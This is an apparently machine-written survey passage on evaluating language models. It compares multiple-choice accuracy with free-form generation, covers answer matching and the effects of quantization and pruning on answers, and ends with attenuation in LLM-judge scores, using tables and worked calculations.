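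The strongest evidence against a general split between accuracy and writing quality is the correlation of 0.87 between MMLU-Pro and votes on creative writing, which is among the most open-ended kinds of request. GPQA's result in *RSI Arena* also suggests that some tests with fixed answers remain useful. None of these studies repeats the same comparison over several years, so they can't show whether the link is weakening, but they make it unlikely that it has disappeared across models in general.

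Both sides could be right, because a widening gap between exam and writing scores doesn't have to lower the correlation between them across models. Suppose three successive models score 40, 70 and 95 on an exam and 20, 30 and 40 on a writing test with a comparable scale. The gap grows from 20 points to 55, yet the correlation is almost exactly 1. The newest model would write much worse than its exam score suggests, but the exam would still rank all three models correctly. Kapoor and colleagues' claim is a good reason not to treat exam scores as a measure of how well models handle open-ended work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models with higher exam scores write better.

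### Using both kinds of test

Zheng and colleagues concluded from their table that no single benchmark can determine a model's quality, and recommended testing models on both standard benchmarks and human preference. Two pairs of models in the table support this conclusion, because each pair nearly ties on one benchmark but differs clearly on the other. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B (all) have almost the same MMLU accuracy, 47.0% and 47.1%, but their MT-Bench scores are 2.61 and 6.00. Vicuna-7B (selected) and Vicuna-7B (all) have almost the same MT-Bench score, 5.95 and 6.00, but the second, which was tuned on 77 times as much data, is nearly ten points more accurate on MMLU.

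## Whether picking the right answer means being able to write it

To test whether a model that picks the right answer to a question could also have written it, researchers have to give the model the same question with and without answer options and compare the results question by question. Correlations across models can't show this. Early studies mostly replaced likelihood scoring with written answers but still gave the model the options.

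### Likelihood scoring and written choices

Lyu and colleagues compared likelihood scoring with written replies in 2024, using ten models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families. They ran MMLU, TruthfulQA and Belebele, a reading-comprehension test that exists in 122 language variants. For each question, they checked whether the option with the highest probability was also the one the model chose in writing. These are some of their results for letter scoring on MMLU:

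| Model | Same choice both ways (%) | Accuracy by letter (%) | Accuracy in writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 24.8 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.2 | 36.2 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.3 | 31.8 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 56.6 | 55.5 |

The letter scores for LLaMA-1-7B are practically useless for predicting what it would write, because the two methods agree about as often as random choices among four options would, which is 25% of the time. The methods agree much better for LLaMA-2-70B-chat, but they still give different answers on more than 15% of the questions, even though its two accuracy scores are only 1.1 points apart.

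In the published examples, the written replies name an option by its letter, so the prompts evidently included the options. The study therefore shows that likelihood scoring can misidentify the option a model would choose, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered without a list.

Lyu and colleagues also compared models' accuracy in each MMLU subject with their Chatbot Arena ratings. The two rankings matched best in subjects such as politics and world religions, and worst in those such as college mathematics and physics. With only five models, chance alone would make some of the 57 subjects match the ratings much better than others.

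One reason for the mismatches is that letter scoring looks only at the first token of the reply, and tuned models often begin with something other than a letter, such as "Sure" or a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six tuned models and found mismatches on between 9.0% and 51.4% of MMLU questions. The highest rate was for Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.9% by letter and 41.0% in writing. It refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but letter scoring still recorded a choice for each one. The prompt can also distort the first token. When the prompt for a set of survey questions included a sample answer of "C", letter scoring recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

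Written choices also seem more stable than first-token choices. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that they changed less when the researchers altered the questions, except with Mistral, whose written and first-token choices matched anyway.

It can be hard to tell which option a model chose in a written reply. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and record the option chosen in each. In one illustration, a model discusses what a desert is like and concludes that the answer "may be C", the correct option. Letter scoring gives A, and a program that searches for set phrases finds no answer. When the prompt requires a fixed format, the model answers D.

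Letter scoring agreed with the human readers at κ = 0.94 when models answered in a fixed format, but at 0.75 when they could reply as they liked. Agreement for the phrase search fell from 0.98 to 0.91, and to 0.84 when the models reasoned before answering. These scoring errors can hide a real improvement. By phrase search, the models' average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed format. With a language model trained to extract answers, the figures were 60.3% and 58.0%.

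### Removing the options

Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, went further and hid the options. They first removed MMLU questions that make no sense without a list, such as those asking "which of the following", and kept 7,223. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B got 54.0% of these right when it chose a letter, but 39.7% when it answered without seeing the options and GPT-4 matched each reply to the closest option.

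Models sometimes chose the right answer but failed to write it, and sometimes did the reverse. Alpaca-13B correctly chose "Suburbs" from a list when asked where in a US city you would expect to find planned communities, but repeated the question when it had no list. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B chose 135 as the answer to 1,224 divided by 9, but wrote the correct answer, 136, when it had no options.

Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, did the same with five stronger models and 23,839 questions from nine multiple-choice tests. GPT-4 checked each free reply against the correct answer, and its verdicts agreed well with a human check of 100 replies (κ = 0.83). On average, accuracy was about 26 points lower without the answer options.

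Some of that drop is simply the loss of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, its score will be k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. The last column below applies this correction to the MMLU results:

| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) | With options, corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 83.0 |
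| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.5 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.7 | 56.0 | 54.3 |

Guessing could account for the whole drop in score when the options are removed for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, but only about a third of the drop for GPT-4. Correcting for guessing lowers LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's score with options from 54.0% to 38.7%, slightly below its score without them. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two options will guess better than the correction assumes, and one that tends to pick a tempting wrong option will do worse. Still, a lower score without options doesn't by itself show that a model can pick correct answers it can't write.

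Nor does removing the options necessarily change which model looks best. All five models kept the same order on MMLU.

The largest drops came from questions that have many good answers. HellaSwag asks which of several sentences best continues a scene. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.0% with options and 20.8% without, because a scene can continue in many plausible ways and the answer key contains only one. Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their final leaderboard for this reason. The same model fell from 97.4% to 59.1% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense that may have a milder version of the problem.

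### Generating and choosing as different tasks

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how the two tasks differ in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. When a model generates an answer, it is given only the question, and it succeeds if its reply is any correct answer, in any wording. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given the question, one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors, and it succeeds if it distinguishes the correct answer from the distractors.

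If a question has only one correct answer, a model that could always write it could also pick it from a list. The reverse doesn't hold, because the list may contain clues that have nothing to do with the question. To see how strong these clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on questions that they had kept out of its training:

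| Test | Accuracy from the options alone (%) | Accuracy by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83 | 50 |
| MMLU | 39 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 10 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51 | 10 |

Attempts to improve a test can make this worse. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which apparently made the correct answers easier to spot. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to remove such faults, but the trained classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

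One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The correct answer is 0, since the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. It is also the only one of the ten options without a unit, so a classifier can pick it without using any physics.

These results show that the clues exist, but they don't show that models rely on them when they can also see the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Gemma 3 27B evidently did not use the clue in the nitrogen question. It calculated the change for the gas alone, about 2.9 J/K, both with and without options. When given options, it chose 3.2 J/K as the closest.

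Choosing the closest option often works better than it did there. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without options. When a model's calculation was far off without options, the model often reached the same wrong value with them and then picked the nearest one. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result wasn't listed. The options inflated accuracy even after the researchers corrected for guessing.

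### How well answer matching measures correctness

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching, in which a model compares a reply with a reference answer. This is easier than judging without a reference, which requires an LLM to determine whether the reply is right.

They compared these methods using Scott's π, which has the same formula as Cohen's κ but estimates chance agreement differently. Let p and q be the shares of replies that each method marks correct, and m the average of the two. Then

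chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems without answer options and picks the right answer to 75 when given options. If it gets 45 right both ways and 20 wrong both ways, the two measures agree on 65 problems. The mean accuracy, m, is 0.625 and chance agreement is 0.53, so π is 0.25. Cohen's κ would be 0.30. The researchers prefer π because κ can reward a method for marking too many answers correct overall.

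The first test used replies by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition maths questions. A rule-based program can reliably check the final answers, and the problems also exist in a multiple-choice version.

| Way of marking | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| Text scoring, with the options hidden from the model | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The model calls each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
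| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

With ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were problems that the model got right when choosing from a list but wrong when writing its own answer. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different problems as correct. Seeing the correct answer also mattered far more than the size of the grading model. Qwen3-1.7B, which saw the correct answer, graded much more accurately than DeepSeek v3, which didn't, despite being hundreds of times smaller.

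No program can check most answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers marked 800 replies to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond questions by hand. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The two also noted which questions had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On those questions, the better matching models, which compare a reply with the correct answer, agreed with a human marker about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring and judges without the correct answer agreed with the human marker much less. Over 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong replies that they accepted.

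This comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the human markers weren't experts in every subject and, like the matching models, compared each reply with the answer key. If the key was wrong, people and models would have made the same mistake. The high agreement therefore shows that a language model can tell when two short answers mean the same thing, which is all that answer matching requires.

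Accuracy on the selected GPQA-Diamond questions fell by over 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best models scored about 60% without them. Guessing can explain only part of the drop. GPQA has four options per question, so correcting for guessing would lower a score of 80% to about 73%.

Rankings also changed among the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared. Several small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their answers. Some open models moved down, such as WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers had optimised them for chat. These changes and the finding by Desai and colleagues that multiple-choice and short-answer tests rank models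 almost alike can both be true if the format moves some models up or down without disturbing the general order.

### Newer models and other subjects

Recent commercial chatbots still choose the right answer more often than they write it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about same-day BBC stories. For one day's questions, they ran 850 pairs of multiple-choice and free-response items, and three language models graded the free responses against the correct answers. Without options, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average, and 11 to 13 points lower for the best systems. At the accuracy these chatbots reached, guessing among the five options would explain only about three points of the average drop. The weakest chatbots lost the most, so the multiple-choice scores understated the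 differences between chatbots.

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, report much larger drops in art history. They tested 12 models on 871 questions in seven formats, drawn from Italian school exercises and American Advanced Placement exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on ordinary multiple choice but only 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a text. They conclude that knowing art history and being able to use that knowledge are different abilities.

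These comparisons are weaker than the ones above because each format contains different questions. All the questions outside multiple choice are also in Italian, and a program marked the filled-in blanks by comparing spellings. Some of the results look more like trouble with the answer format than ignorance of art. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than weaker models on blanks without a word list, where the 12 models averaged 57%. Asking for a short justification changed one model's score on blanks with a word list by 41 points. The 12 models averaged slightly less with a word list, at 55%, although a list should have helped if recognising an answer were much easier than producing one.

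Spinaci and colleagues also say that multiple-choice performance does not predict performance on filling blanks or placing words, but their overall results suggest that it does predict how models rank. When the multiple-choice score is removed from each model's overall average, the rank correlation between that score and the average on the other six formats is 0.95, though two of those six also involve choosing from options. Multiple choice is a poor predictor mainly among the models that score highest on it. Five models scored between 94.3% and 96.5% on multiple choice, but their averages on the other formats ranged from about 60% to 81%.

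Two medical studies found that models can also do better when they write freely than when they choose from options. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six clinical cases in both formats, with the same patient, image and question. The two verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs. In ten of these, the model passed only when it wrote freely, and in six only when it had options. But six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven models passed in writing and only one passed as a multiple-choice question, so the options for that case may have been the problem.

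In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), models decided how urgently 60 patients needed care. Writing freely instead of choosing a letter raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by 16.7 points but lowered that of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma by 10 points. The smaller model gained most on cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both plausible. When choosing letters, it had usually erred by rating patients as less urgent than they were.

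### Questions with more than one good answer

All of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, and the best of it comes from questions with only one correct meaning. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than a third of the MMLU-Pro questions they marked by hand, which left far fewer on law, psychology and history. Answer matching also measures only correctness, not coherence or style, so a rambling reply that arrives at the right number gets the same full credit as a clear one.

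For other kinds of writing, the gap may be reversed, with writing a good answer easier than picking the best one. Chandak and colleagues point out that generating becomes easier as the set of correct answers grows. If a model tried random replies until one was correct, the expected number of attempts would be the number of possible replies divided by the number of correct ones. Checking an answer doesn't necessarily become easier too. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be very hard. Similarly, a model might write a good condolence letter and still fail to pick which of four letters an examiner considers best.

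A letter isn't simply correct or incorrect, so checking whether it belongs to a set of correct answers can't measure how good it is. Chandak and colleagues say that answer matching doesn't suit tasks such as summarising and translation, and suggest that LLM judges with rubrics may work better for some of them. Those judges' scores would still depend on their own errors and preferences.

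## Whether accuracy still tracks generation after a model is compressed

A compressed model has the same training as the original, so any difference in their writing must come from the compression or from chance. The two main compression methods are quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of the network. Developers usually say the compressed model is unharmed if its scores on MMLU and similar tests barely change.

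### Steady accuracy, changed answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied how compression affected five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, using six quantization methods and seven tests, most of them multiple-choice. Accuracy usually changed by 0 to 2%. The researchers also counted flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The highest flip rate was 13.6%, in a version of Llama-2-7B-chat whose MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

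They then ran the models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the results for the largest Llama model, Llama-2-70B-chat:

| Version | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | Flips on MMLU (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | – | 7.43 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26 | 7.23 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32 | 7.06 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73 | 7.00 |
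| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05 | 6.94 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.45 | 4.26 | 6.80 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65 | 7.02 |

All six compressed versions scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than the original, although none lost even one point of accuracy. Some smaller models scored higher after compression. Llama-2-13B-chat rose from 6.52 to 6.86 with SmoothQuant and to 6.81 with 4-bit bitsandbytes. Dutta and colleagues attribute these increases to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

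The same noise must affect the 70B results. The 8-bit GPTQ version answered MMLU almost exactly as the original did, yet scored 0.2 points lower on MT-Bench. All six comparisons use the same score for the original, so if GPT-4 happened to score it too high, every compressed version would look worse by comparison than it should. Still, 21 of the 28 compressed versions across the five models scored below their originals and five scored above, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the lower scores.

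Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's replies themselves and found about 30 prompts on which compression had visibly damaged the replies. One prompt asks what happens to a satellite's orbit if its speed decreases. The original model's answer was correct, that the radius and period both increase, though its reasoning was muddled. In the 8-bit version's answer, the radius decreases. In the 4-bit version's answer, the radius decreases while the period stays constant. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit version capitalised the second word of each sentence. The researchers describe their reading as subjective and possibly unrepresentative.

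"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" proposes counting flips, answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression, as a warning sign that takes little compute. It reports that larger models with more flips on MMLU tended to have lower MT-Bench scores. Across the six versions in the table, the correlation is −0.71, but it is only −0.08 without the GPTQ version, which compression barely changed. Among the remaining five, the version with the most flips has the second-highest score. Flips can show that a model has changed when its accuracy hasn't, but in this table they don't show which of the changed models write worst.

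### Why flips cancel out

Dutta and colleagues argue that compression can change answers at random and still leave accuracy largely unchanged because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. They explain the difference using the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, so an answer is likely to change only if this gap is small. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat had an average top margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

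Take 1,000 MMLU questions and the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of that model. The original's accuracy is 63.17%, so it gets 632 right and 368 wrong. Compression changes 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones:

| Original answer | Questions | Answers that change | Now right | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 632 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Wrong | 368 | 49 | 24 | 25 |

The published flip rate of 5.65% means about 56 flips in 1,000 questions. Of these, 32 are right answers lost, so the other 24 are wrong answers that became right. The compressed model gets 624 right, so accuracy falls by 0.8 points while 81 answers change. If the 49 wrong answers that changed had moved at random to the other three options, only 16 would have become right and accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points. About half became right, presumably because the correct option was often already the model's second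 choice.

Later studies support this account. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as adding random noise to the margin. If m is the original margin and σ the typical size of the noise, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ only 2%. The study covers quantized reward models, which score replies, and between 89% and 100% of their flips were on comparisons with a margin below two σ. The formula worked less well for LLM judges. For one small judge it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, and 37.6% did.

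The noise also has no consistent direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, token by token. Where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it.

Felicio's measurements show why compression is more likely to change free text than exam answers. A model makes one choice per question on MMLU but 200 in a 200-token reply, where each choice also affects the ones after it. If compression changed 2% of the model's top choices, independently of each other, 98% of 200-token replies would differ from the original. But many close choices are between words that would work equally well, so a different reply isn't necessarily worse.

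Flip counts can also depend on which questions the computer processes together. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. With the 8-bit bitsandbytes method, regrouping the questions changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantization had. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version they tested was almost unaffected. Dutta and colleagues used the same 8-bit method, so some of their 8-bit flips may have the same cause.

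Abbas and colleagues also found that whether a compressed model keeps its accuracy can depend on how its answers are scored. On a test of spotting false statements, one 4-bit model gained 9.8 points under text scoring but lost 13.6 points on the same questions under letter scoring. Across all their comparisons, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, while noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. Quantization had changed how much the models favored options in certain positions, but that explained only part of the disagreement.

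### Quantization that does little harm

Several studies have found that mild quantization does not detectably harm accuracy or writing. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) reports that an 8-bit floating-point format was "essentially lossless" on both academic and real-world benchmarks, and that good 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats lowered scores by only a few percent per task. In *LegalEval-Q* (2025), the quality score for legal text by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 79.6 at 16 bits to 78.8 at 8 bits, which was not a significant change. MMLU accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 70.5% to 69.1%.

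Results at 4 bits are more mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three LLM judges scored a small sample of Qwen2.5-7B's explanations of its own answers. All three rated the 4-bit model's prose explanations 0.1 to 0.7 points lower for coherence and trustworthiness. But when the explanation was a version of the input rewritten to change the model's answer, the 4-bit model scored the same or slightly higher. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), quantizing three sizes of Qwen 3.5 to 4 bits made no detectable difference to how well they carried out data tasks, though the study was too small to rule out moderate effects at every size.

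Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found larger losses with a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B. An LLM judge rated 66.0% of the original model's replies to real users' prompts as successful, compared with 57.7% for the 4-bit version. With 300 prompts, that drop is only just larger than sampling error. MMLU accuracy also fell, by 4.4 points, so checking it would have given some warning.

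At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost about the same share of its above-chance score on the coding test HumanEval as on the multiple-choice test GPQA. Its HumanEval score fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, a loss of 78%. Its GPQA accuracy fell only from 31.0% to 25.9%, but blind guessing gives 25%, so it lost 85% of its margin over chance. On BBQ, a test of social bias with three options per question, the same calculation gives a loss of only 15%, so some multiple-choice results did hold up better than coding.

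The choice of judge can also create an apparent effect of compression or hide one. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a small judge from the same family as the tested models labeled 4.2% of open-ended replies as biased at 4 bits and 7.8% under heavier compression to one bit. An independent judge labeled 24% to 27% as biased throughout, with hardly any rise.

### Answers a pruned model can pick but not write

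The most direct way to test whether compression affects choosing an answer differently from writing one is to give a model the same questions in both formats. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-8B before and after pruning half of its weights, without retraining. The test used 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each prompt included a passage containing the answer. There were three response formats. In open generation, the model wrote a short answer. In the intermediate format, it saw the correct answer and three wrong ones but still had to write its choice. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers scored the text of each of the four options.

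The three formats start from very different accuracies, so Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the accuracy the model could have lost. The normalised drop was 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 for writing with the options in view and 0.05 for multiple choice.

They then took the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in open generation and by multiple choice, and counted those that the pruned model still got right by multiple choice but got wrong in open generation. These made up 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. They tested several languages because pruning damages some far more than others. In English, overall accuracy in open generation fell by only 1.1 points, presumably because other answers went from wrong to right, as with flips.

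For most of these questions, the first token of the right answer still ranked near the top after compression. It had usually been the model's top choice, and its median rank was now 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. On questions that even the original model couldn't answer, the median was 17. A model that always writes its top choice will miss a right token ranked third or fourth, but it can still choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test because the test rules out nearly all the tokens that now rank higher.

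If the pruned model still ranks the right answer near the top, letting it sample less likely words should sometimes recover that answer. On a subset of the questions, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose the most likely word, but the share of questions with a right answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Sampling doesn't repair the model for users, since somebody has to know which of the ten answers is right. It recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the knowledge may actually have been lost.

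Showing the model one solved example also reduced the accuracy lost to pruning, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. This fits the idea that pruning demoted the correct answer, but it also suggests that some of the failures were in the answer's phrasing rather than its content.

One of the published examples is consistent with this. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but not false. The researchers marked it wrong because it didn't contain the text of the expected answer. Other ways of comparing the wording gave the same overall pattern, but using a language model to match answers would have been a better check.

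Wen and colleagues tested whether the multiple-choice questions were too easy by replacing the wrong options with whichever answers to other questions looked most like the right one. Pruning then lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, similar to the drop from 90.0% to 86.8% with the usual options. The share of answers that the model could pick but not write was also almost the same (26.5% against 27.2%). This test controls for similar spelling but leaves other shortcuts. The right answer comes from the passage and most answers to other questions would not appear there, so a model could often choose correctly by matching words.

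Pruning also hurt open generation more than multiple choice in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and on a second set of questions. The exception was Qwen3 models below eight billion parameters, where pruning hurt multiple choice at least as much, so a tester measuring accuracy would have noticed the damage. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is also small and had the highest share of questions for which it could pick the right answer but not write it.

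All of this evidence comes from severely pruned models giving answers of a few words. It shows that multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how often a compressed model answers correctly when asked directly, but not whether its longer replies remain clear or useful.

### Removing whole layers

A blunter form of pruning removes some of the stacked layers that a language model uses to process text. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) showed that models could lose many of their later layers with little effect on MMLU, even though their next-token predictions got worse. Dutta and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-13B and found that flips rose almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy stayed steady at first.

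In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and written tests after removing eight layers of one type from Mistral-7B-Instruct. These were either attention layers, which carry information between tokens, or MLP layers, which process each token separately.

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
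|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Written-answer average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

By the multiple-choice average alone, removing the attention layers slightly improved the model. Removing the MLP layers lowered that average by five points but left the model almost unable to produce a correct written answer. In a similar experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct could still solve a simple word problem after losing four layers of either type. After losing eight, it produced strings of digits or repeated phrases such as "and your year".

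He and colleagues explain the difference by following the damage through the model. At each step, the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Removing a layer barely changed the pattern of the raw scores, but the exponential magnified small differences, so the probabilities shifted much more. The relative probabilities of a few answer options stayed fairly stable, and a multiple-choice test uses only those, once per question. Writing a reply uses probabilities across the whole vocabulary for every token, and each error affects the tokens that follow.

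The exponential can't be the full explanation because it never changes the order of the tokens, so only the raw scores matter if a model always writes its top choice. The large number of competing tokens and the build-up of errors apply either way, and the slip to third or fourth place that Wen and colleagues measured is the kind of change that would start that build-up.

Retraining a pruned model narrows the gap between its classification accuracy and its writing but does not close it. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the pruned models on replies written by the original models. The Llama model recovered to nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on written ones. Retraining it specifically on school maths raised its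 GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

But these written tests are mostly maths and code, so the gap may have as much to do with the kind of task as with writing. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell to an average of 29% after pruning, although the models had to write almost nothing. They had lost some of their ability to calculate, which most multiple-choice tests in the study hardly require. Removing single layers had little effect on how well the models summarised news articles, a task closer to ordinary writing.

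The effect of compression depends on which parts of a model a developer removes, as well as how much. Some recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many small sub-networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed half of these experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On maths and coding problems, the pruned model kept 92.8% of its original accuracy in a single attempt. With hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, it solved as many problems as before. When half of the layers were removed instead, the model solved only 9.4% as many, even with repeated attempts.

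When Song and Zheng removed 80% of the experts, correct solutions to competition maths problems became very rare but did not disappear. The pruned model needed 1,319 attempts per problem to solve 90% as many problems as the original model eventually could, while the original needed 20. The study included no multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether accuracy would have revealed the decline.

There is little direct evidence on longer prose. *PIP* (2025), which introduces a method for choosing which layers to remove, reports that pruned models wrote long texts about as fluently and accurately as the originals, but it supports this with only sample texts. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a single late layer from Mistral, its scores on the written tests didn't drop, but its text became much more repetitive because it kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

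## Whether LLM judges reward quality or style

Several of the studies that found a weak link between accuracy and writing quality used an LLM judge to score the writing. More accurate models might write better without the judge's scores showing it. This objection doesn't apply to results obtained without an LLM judge, such as the finding that human labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time. The objection matters most for Wang and colleagues' tuning experiment, where win rates judged by GPT-4 had a correlation of only 0.28 with MMLU accuracy.

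### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge's score for each model is the true quality of its writing plus a random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between models. Random errors don't rise or fall with accuracy, so they add nothing on average to the top of the formula for Pearson's r. But they spread the scores out, which makes the bottom larger and the correlation smaller. Errors in the accuracy scores have the same effect. Statisticians call this attenuation:

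observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of judge scores)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.54, or about 0.59.

Attenuation can't explain the result of the tuning experiment. If accuracy has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 would fall to 0.28 only if the win rates had a reliability of about 0.14. Their reliability is more than 0.99, because each win rate came from 805 instructions and so had a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points, while the seven win rates shown earlier have a standard deviation of 31 points.

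Among similar models, random error matters much more. If true win rates have a standard deviation of only three points, a test with 80 prompts has a reliability of about 0.22, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.36.

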